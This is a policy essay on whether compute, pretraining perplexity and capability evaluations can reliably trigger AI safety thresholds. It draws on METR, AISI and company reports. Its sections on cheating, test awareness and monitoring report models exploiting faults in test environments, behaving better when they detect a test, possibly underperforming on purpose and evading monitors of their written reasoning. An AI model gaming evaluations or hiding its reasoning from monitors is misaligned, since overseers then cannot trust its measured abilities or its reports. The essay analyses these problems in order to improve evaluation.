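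Cohere's primer draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who ran the company's research lab at the time. Hooker argues that compute tracks neither capability nor risk well. Developers can make a model more capable without more compute by cleaning its training data, improving its design or tuning the finished model to follow instructions and use tools. Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. This is limited evidence about compute, because developers can train a small model for longer, so size is only a rough guide to the compute used. Compute is even less directly tied to risk, which also depends on what data a model learned from, where people use it and how much safety work its developer did. Doctors can treat low birth weight as a warning because good evidence links it to harm, but nobody has comparable evidence for compute.

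Cohere sells AI models and stood to gain from lighter rules. Still, events since 2024 have supported what Hooker wrote about capability.

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a problem in writing before they answer, which uses more computation on each question. After pretraining, the main stage of training on text, developers teach them to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* covers benchmark results from o1 and from systems that attempt the same problem many times. In the middle of the score range, each extra percentage point multiplied the cost by roughly the same factor. A customer with enough money can therefore get better results from a model without any increase in its training compute.

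Training has become more efficient too. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer. 机器之心 also reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, because companies use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the operation count for a single run no longer indicates how strong the resulting model is.

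Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25. That would cover more of today's strong models, but it would also cover many weaker ones, and better methods would make the new threshold less effective, as they did the old one.

The laws require reporting and extra scrutiny for models above their compute thresholds, so compute only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. If a weak model exceeds the threshold, its developer loses some time on paperwork and tests. But the law doesn't prompt anyone to examine a strong model that stays below it, and McCandlish's disclosure suggests that leading models can now do so.

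### How perplexity works

A language model writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To measure perplexity, a tester feeds the model a text and records the probability the model gave each token that actually came next.

Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each (0.69, 1.39 and 2.08) and averages them to get 1.39. This average is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 4, meaning the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a log-perplexity of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5.

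Developers can take this measurement as soon as pretraining ends, before any reinforcement learning.

### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the models did not see in training. The second column below converts each score into the probability the model typically gave the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

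| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model | Abilities that Pachocki links to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Models from 2026 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Not named | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
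| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | None yet | Unknown |

Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later training mostly draws them out. He concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A limit at 0.70 would hold back a model with an ability that nobody has imagined and that a list of hazards therefore can't include.

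He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. He gives the example of a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable as models improve. Further limits would follow.

The news site PYMNTS pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist set no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* cites a Reuters report that he also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Eight days later, in its 30 November statement, OpenAI put perplexity "alongside other evaluations" and made monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing) its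 first criterion. Anthropic's Amodei asked for legislation the same day, but OpenAI's statement includes no number or enforcer, so the company has so far described a kind of trigger without setting one.

### Whose text, whose tokens?

Pachocki names four weaknesses in his measure. Laboratories use different test texts, the score doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible score.

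The difference in test texts became obvious on 4 December, when Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.279 on Anthropic's test, and GPT-4o, released a month earlier, scored about 0.904 on OpenAI's. Because the tests use different texts, these scores don't show which model predicts better.

Even on the same text, scores depend on how each company's software splits the text into tokens, because the score is the total loss divided by the number of tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 200 on a passage. If one company splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their scores are 1.0 and 0.8. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing by the passage's length in bytes instead. Microsoft could compare MAI-2 Base's score of 0.819 directly with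 those of OpenAI's models only because MAI-2 Base uses the same tokens and Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because OpenAI admits that it held out little data. He also mentions a concern that the curve may not correct for a change, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. A neutral body could fix most of these problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it could build a shared test fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group).

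### What the score misses

A shared test would still leave out reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the progress since 2024. 机器之心 reports the figures Kaplan used to make this point. The last column is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
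| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

In 2026, by contrast, progress in perplexity sped up far more than progress on the capabilities index. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate for METR that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The fourth weakness Pachocki identifies makes it even harder to convert one measure into the other. As scores approach the unknown minimum, he expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger jumps in ability. The step from 0.76 to 0.70 may therefore matter more than the step from 0.91 to 0.85, but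 nobody can say by how much.

Yudkowsky objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the curve. Pachocki says much the same but takes it as a reason to watch the general measure. But if Yudkowsky is right that the past sequence was unpredictable, it gives little basis for stopping at 0.70 rather than 0.74. Mowshowitz adds that mathematical ability and perplexity improved over a period when nearly everything about the models was improving, so the breakthrough at 0.76 may have had other causes.

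A lower score does not guarantee more correct answers, a caution that PYMNTS attributes to researchers at Google DeepMind. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) sets out the mathematics. Two yes-or-no questions can show the effect. One model gives the right answer a probability of 51% both times, so its first choice is always right, and it scores 0.67. Another gives the right answers probabilities of 99% and 40%. It gets the second question wrong but scores 0.46, which is better because it is lower.

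### Keeping to a limit

A developer trying to get around a perplexity limit would need to make its model score worse than its abilities warrant. Larsen and colleagues describe a crude way to do this, which is to train a model never to use the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, although it may be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but it is less clear how they should judge a company that changes its training goal to something other than predicting the next token, which might be an honest improvement. Kaplan points out that a company loses almost nothing from a bad perplexity score, because customers don't pay for pretraining loss. To lower its score on a general test of ability, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about how good its product is.

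Kaplan also thinks a cap would push companies towards heavy reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which he considers the riskier way to gain ability. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a mistake in the rewards of one can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated audits, four models that went through later training together scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for misaligned behaviour, with the score falling as the base model grew stronger. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it is thin. The strongest of the four was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which could explain its good behaviour. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing their reasoning down. Both dangers are real, but neither company has shown which is larger.

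Larsen and colleagues warn that if researchers kept finding better training methods while a cap stopped companies from using them, someone could steal the unused methods, or a company could catch up very quickly once the cap was lifted. They also think reinforcement learning on existing base models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They would still welcome a cap if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would slow progress for a time and companies could add other limits later.

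### A number with no harm attached

As a measurement, perplexity has advantages over tests for named hazards. It costs little to measure, it doesn't saturate as models improve, and developers can forecast it. The unreleased OpenAI model from November scored 0.732, according to 机器之心. At the pace that Cotra and colleagues calculated, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later. Nobody can make a similar estimate of when a model will be able to guide a novice to a weapon.

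The drawback of the 0.70 limit is that nobody can say what harm a model at 0.69 would cause. Without a threat model, a company cannot choose specific safeguards and can only apply general measures, such as securing the weights, monitoring the model more closely or stopping development. It would also struggle to explain to a customer or competitor why the limit is 0.70.

A general limit can also be set at the wrong level. Suleyman puts the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol close to Microsoft's 0.819. Sol and an internal model that OpenAI describes as similar in scale took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face. A limit of 0.70 would probably have applied to neither model.

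Perplexity is more useful for deciding when to test for hazards. Developers could agree, for example, that each 0.03 fall in perplexity on a shared test requires a full round of hazard tests and access for outside evaluators. The hazard tests would come at regular steps in general ability, even when nobody expected anything new, and a poorly chosen number would waste some testing time instead of halting a programme. Compute could serve the same purpose before training starts, if regulators kept lowering the threshold as methods improved.

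Neither company proposes to rely on perplexity alone. Pachocki wants limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would also track a model's general ability after all its training, along with two named hazards, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

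## Do tests show what a model can do?

A developer can use perplexity to decide when to test a model and written criteria to decide what to test for, but a test can only establish the minimum a model can do. If a model breaks into a mock network once, it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have worded the instructions badly, left out a useful tool or stopped the run too soon.

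Evaluators treat a test score as a lower bound on what a model can do. Testers try only a few of the possible set-ups, so their best result can't be higher than the best anyone could get, and is usually lower.

Chance makes failures even harder to interpret. METR runs each task in its main set of tests six times. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail all six runs 53% of the time, but it has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts. After six failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 39%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 failures in a row.

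A test score is a valid lower bound on a model's ability only if the model's successes are genuine. A model that cheats, or that saw the answers in training, can get a score that overstates its ability.

### What better elicitation adds

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly from the British government's AI Security Institute, measured how much a score depends on the computation that testers allow. They gave each model a much larger token budget than usual, let it summarise its earlier work when it ran out of room, and let it submit new answers. The gains below are averages over six models.

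| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
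| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the software tests rose only slightly, partly because testers already use large budgets for them. The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. Newer models generally did better at large budgets, so tests with a small fixed budget may underestimate each new generation by more.

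The cyber results matter most for existing thresholds. The institute tested ten models on 71 cybersecurity puzzles, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. The tests therefore did not show the most that any of the models could do.

Allowing repeated submissions also raised scores on the five tests in the table by 6 to 17 points. On some tests, part of the gain came from telling the model whether its last answer was right. This feedback is realistic because an attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked.

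Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on the same general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds when runs spoiled by a software defect were excluded, and by 14 points when they were included. GPT-5.5's gap was about 6 points.

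Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder tasks the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a better scaffold. The size of the gap is uncertain because Starace worked alone, turned off the models' reasoning mode, and gave one scaffold different tools from the other two. But other researchers have reported a similar gap. Starace cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. A trigger set at 50% on that test would have gone off only with heavy elicitation.

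### When the tasks run out

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR first estimates how long skilled people take over each task, usually by paying them to attempt it. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve to the results:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the model has an even chance of success, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To fit the curve well, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Once a model succeeds at nearly every task, a few of the longest tasks determine h.

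METR's current test set has 228 tasks, and only 5 of them take a person 16 hours or more. In a notice on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In May 2026, it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. *How to game the METR plot* describes the same weakness for shorter tasks. In 2025 the best models were in the range of one to four hours, which had only 14 tasks. The topics of the tasks were public, so a developer could have trained its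 models on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

The human times are uncertain too. In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in them might cut the best models' time horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend over time hardly changed in that analysis, so METR's figures are better evidence of how fast models improve than of how capable a particular model is, which is what a trigger depends on.

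Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) recalculated the results and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

#### Which success rate matters

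In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objects that METR is running out of hard enough tasks only at a 50% success rate, and that its tests still have plenty of room to measure progress at 80% and more at 95%. He is right that a business can't rely on software that fails half the time. But an attacker who can easily try again may need only one success, so even a 50% horizon (the length of task a model is expected to complete half the time) can understate that danger. Reliability matters more when a failed attempt would expose the attacker or use up scarce materials.

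#### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score most of them, whereas real work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data of this kind to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work.

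Scores can still be treated as lower bounds, but only for work like the work in the test. METR (2026) noted in January that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer than for its software tasks. A long software horizon is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

### When a model cheats

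In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. It got three very different results, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
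|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which is probably wrong for some tasks. Counting it as a success assumes that exploiting a fault is as good as doing the work. Excluding these runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

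METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest would put Sol level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. METR still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had given it, so the outside assessment depended partly on OpenAI's own measurements.

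Some newer models appear to cheat less. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, ran 25 scenarios in which a model could get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If rates stay low, testers will have less trouble deciding how to score runs in which a model cheats.

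A low rate may also mean that the model has noticed the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task to say that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and this comparison used one obviously artificial task.

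### When a model recognises a test

Testers want to know what a model will do for customers or attackers, but a test score doesn't show this if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025, OpenAI described an experimental training run during which the rate at which a model identified its situation as a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

The system cards of late 2026, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, describe further increases in test awareness. Anthropic had an investigator examine the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, and a judge score the findings. In 43% of the audits, recognising the test appeared to shape a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little idea of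 how much this changed the results, or in which direction. OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also showed much more test awareness than earlier models, and thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, finds evidence in both directions about its effect.

Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that models behaved worse when they knew someone was watching. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

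The models' success rate depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test cases to real cases only roughly. But if the error depends on a model's guess about the test's purpose, testers can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

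More realistic tests help only for a time, because newer models detect signs of testing that earlier ones missed. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that models can recognize even simulations built from real conversations as tests if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

Most of this evidence comes from tests of how models behave, whereas capability thresholds concern what they can do. A model might deliberately underperform on a test of a dangerous skill, but there is much less evidence of this. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). This method depends on written reasoning that testers can trust. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, so the same check may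 now be less reassuring.

### Faults in the test itself

Some scores are wrong because the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, was for a time a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole set), had checks that reject correct solutions.

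OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. A test with both faults can fail to flag a capable model and wrongly flag one that has memorized answers, and the total score doesn't show which error is larger.

Faulty questions also lower the highest score a model can get honestly. Lee gives the example of MMLU, an older test of general knowledge in which about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A model can't score much above 93% without cheating, and the leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. Differences that small may be random, so a cutoff in that range could separate models largely by luck.

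### The logic of a precautionary declaration

Developers have responded to these problems with precautionary declarations, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4. They make these declarations when tests can no longer rule out the danger, without waiting for proof of it.

The reasoning is sound because wrongly treating a model as safe can cost more than wrongly treating it as dangerous. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and that filters would prevent $20 billion of damage if it is. The expected benefit is $1 billion, so the developer should install filters that cost $200 million, even though the model is probably harmless. At that price, filters are worth installing whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. These figures are invented, but they show why it makes sense to act before anyone has proof.

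If a threshold counts as reached whenever the top of the confidence interval passes it, a model can cross it because the measurement is uncertain as well as because the model is dangerous. With a threshold set at a time horizon of 60 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would cross it, at 66 hours, while the later Claude Mythos Preview would not, at 55. METR had rated Mythos Preview as the more capable of the two, but the measurement for Opus 4.6 was less certain.

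A declaration also becomes less informative as models improve. OpenAI rated GPT-5 High for biological risk in August 2025 and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November 2026. The safeguards may be right for both models, but the public can no longer tell from the label how much the danger has grown.

Commercial incentives can also distort testing. A developer with weak tests can rule out very little, so a strict precautionary rule would make it declare early that its model has reached the threshold. Better tests might later show that the model falls short, but the developer has little commercial reason to invest in them unless it can withdraw its declaration. A company that wants to avoid declaring can keep looking for one more test that its model fails.

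Precaution is hardest to sustain at the upper thresholds, where the response may be a halt. If a halt costs $5 billion in the same invented example, it is worth ordering only when the chance of danger exceeds 25%. Developers therefore have a reason to act on doubt alone at lower levels but to ask for positive evidence at higher ones. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its upper biological level, though the model did somewhat better than its predecessors. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have changed it. Unless a company specifies this beforehand, outsiders can't tell whether it weighed the evidence carefully or chose the answer that suited it.

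### What a reliable measurement would need

#### Independent testers with real access

For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a version of the model with its safeguards removed, along with the model's full written reasoning. If the safeguards are left in place, testers may be measuring refusals instead of ability, and they will find cheating harder to detect if they can't read the full reasoning. In the GPT-5 evaluation, METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist meant to reveal anything that could make the results misleading.

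Access on these terms gives the developer some control over what evaluators publish. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post on Sol before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

METR had deeper access to Anthropic in 2026, when it spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives the main result as progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the published version omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. Independent measurement narrowed the dispute over whether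 Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but Anthropic still made the decision. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the report showed that the company had already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered it.

Outside testers also need enough time and staff. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's horizon. In early September 2026, its public list still had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI had agreed by December to let some outside evaluators work inside the company.

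#### Harder tasks

Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers $50 an hour or more. Several people would have to finish each task to give a dependable average. Finding skilled people who can leave their jobs for a month may be a larger obstacle than the cost.

METR released a harder set of tests in November 2026, with an accompanying post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks, for which human completion times are estimates, and more open-ended tasks. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

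Open-ended tasks give testers more room to measure strong models and are closer to real research. But people have to judge the results, which takes longer than automatic scoring and allows more disagreement.

#### Error bars that affect the decision

McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report a curve of performance against computation instead of a single score. A regulator could then see what poorly funded and wealthy attackers might each achieve, and whether performance was still improving when the test stopped.

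A trigger also needs a rule for handling uncertainty in test results. Suppose a company sets a threshold at a 20-hour time horizon. Under METR's standard scoring, Sol's estimate is 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Sol crosses the threshold only if the company uses the upper end of the interval. Anterola and colleagues use the lower end of an interval in their cyber proposal, which guards against false alarms but misses more models that have crossed the threshold.

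Before seeing the result, the company would have to choose which end of the range counts, how to score cheating, how many runs to make and how much computation to allow. With Sol, changing only how cheating was scored moved the estimate from 11.3 hours to more than 270, so a company that chose its method afterwards could get almost any verdict it wanted.

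## Do test results show how much harm a model could cause?

Even if a company fixes its scoring rules in advance and nobody disputes the result, that result describes only what the model did in the test, while a trigger is meant to address what people might do with the model afterwards. A model can have an impressive ability that adds little danger because something else still stops the attacker. It can also help people do harm in a way that no test looked for. The gap between test results and potential harm differs between biology, cybersecurity and AI research, and so does the evidence about it.

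### Novices in a laboratory

By 2025, leading models outscored experts on written questions about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. To test whether AI models also help beginners work with real equipment, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in a Massachusetts laboratory from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them access to AI models and the web, and the other 76 access to the web with AI tools blocked.

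Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Laboratories use this virus as a harmless carrier of genes. The models included Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 was available for roughly the last two weeks.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Five people completed it without AI and four with it. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, and the subject experts and experienced forecasters in a companion study had also predicted far more.

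| Share completing the core sequence | Web only | Web and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Nine successes are too few to show whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

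Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimate that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might also reduce success. They put the probability of at least some benefit at about 85%, and other results also favor AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

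If AI raised the chance of success 1.4-fold on each of three independent tasks, it would raise the chance of completing all three 2.7-fold. The completion rates show no sign of such an increase, but nine successes are too few to rule it out.

#### Why good answers didn't help more

Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. An expert might notice the mistake, but a beginner would order the materials and lose days. Both the AI users and the web-only group rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while the web-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

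Written tests don't reveal this problem because experts write the questions in precise technical language and already know which answers are wrong. A high score therefore probably overstates how much a model would help a novice. A trial in which a model helps novices little is also weak evidence about how much it would help trained scientists, who can filter out bad advice. The trial is relevant to the companies' lower biological thresholds but hardly to the upper ones.

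In Anthropic's trials with written laboratory plans, Claude Opus 4 produced a 1.82-fold gain, compared with the 1.4-fold estimate from Hong and colleagues, whose participants could also use Opus 4. The results are compatible, since 1.82 lies well inside Hong's interval and a plan is only part of the job. Hong and colleagues found that most public studies with human participants tested planning or looking up information. The few that involved laboratory work, including one by Anthropic, were short or had ten participants or fewer.

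The trial is also an imperfect check on Anthropic's precautionary declaration for Opus 4 and OpenAI's for GPT-5. If the true effect was near zero, both were probably false alarms, but the trial's interval includes a doubling, which Anthropic treats as a warning signal for plans. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

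The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial, and AI companies benefit from a reassuring result. However, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had used AI.

This evidence can justify precaution but not a particular cutoff on a written test, because nobody knows how much a model with a given score improves people's success in the laboratory. A better study would use the same models in both the written tests and the laboratory trial, and repeat this with each new generation, starting with the 2026 models. If laboratory success rose with the scores, developers could base a cutoff on that relationship. The trial would have to be larger, since by a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 13.2% takes roughly 250 to 300 people in each group.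 Giving people more time would also help, since more of them would finish.

### A network without defenders

Testing a model on a practice network is closer to a real cyberattack than a quiz is to laboratory work. The 32-step practice network that Anterola and colleagues used for their cyber threshold comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, six more than the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

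Anterola and colleagues based their estimate on six successes in ten attempts by a later version of the model, tested by May, according to The Decoder. That version was the first to complete AISI's second range, which simulates an industrial system and which the earlier version had failed to complete. Even if the two versions were equally able, chance would produce a gain at least as large as the one from 3 to 6 successes about one time in five.

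The range's differences from a real company's network matter more than the small number of runs. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so the model didn't have to break in. Nobody was watching for intruders, the network had no defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. In a real company, defenders might stop the attack after one careless step. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

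Tests on undefended ranges therefore don't match the wording of company thresholds. A model can reach OpenAI's High level by automating a whole attack on "reasonably hardened targets", but success on an undefended range can't establish that ability. A model can also reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws, and success on the range is at best partial evidence of that.

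#### Attacks that needed less ability

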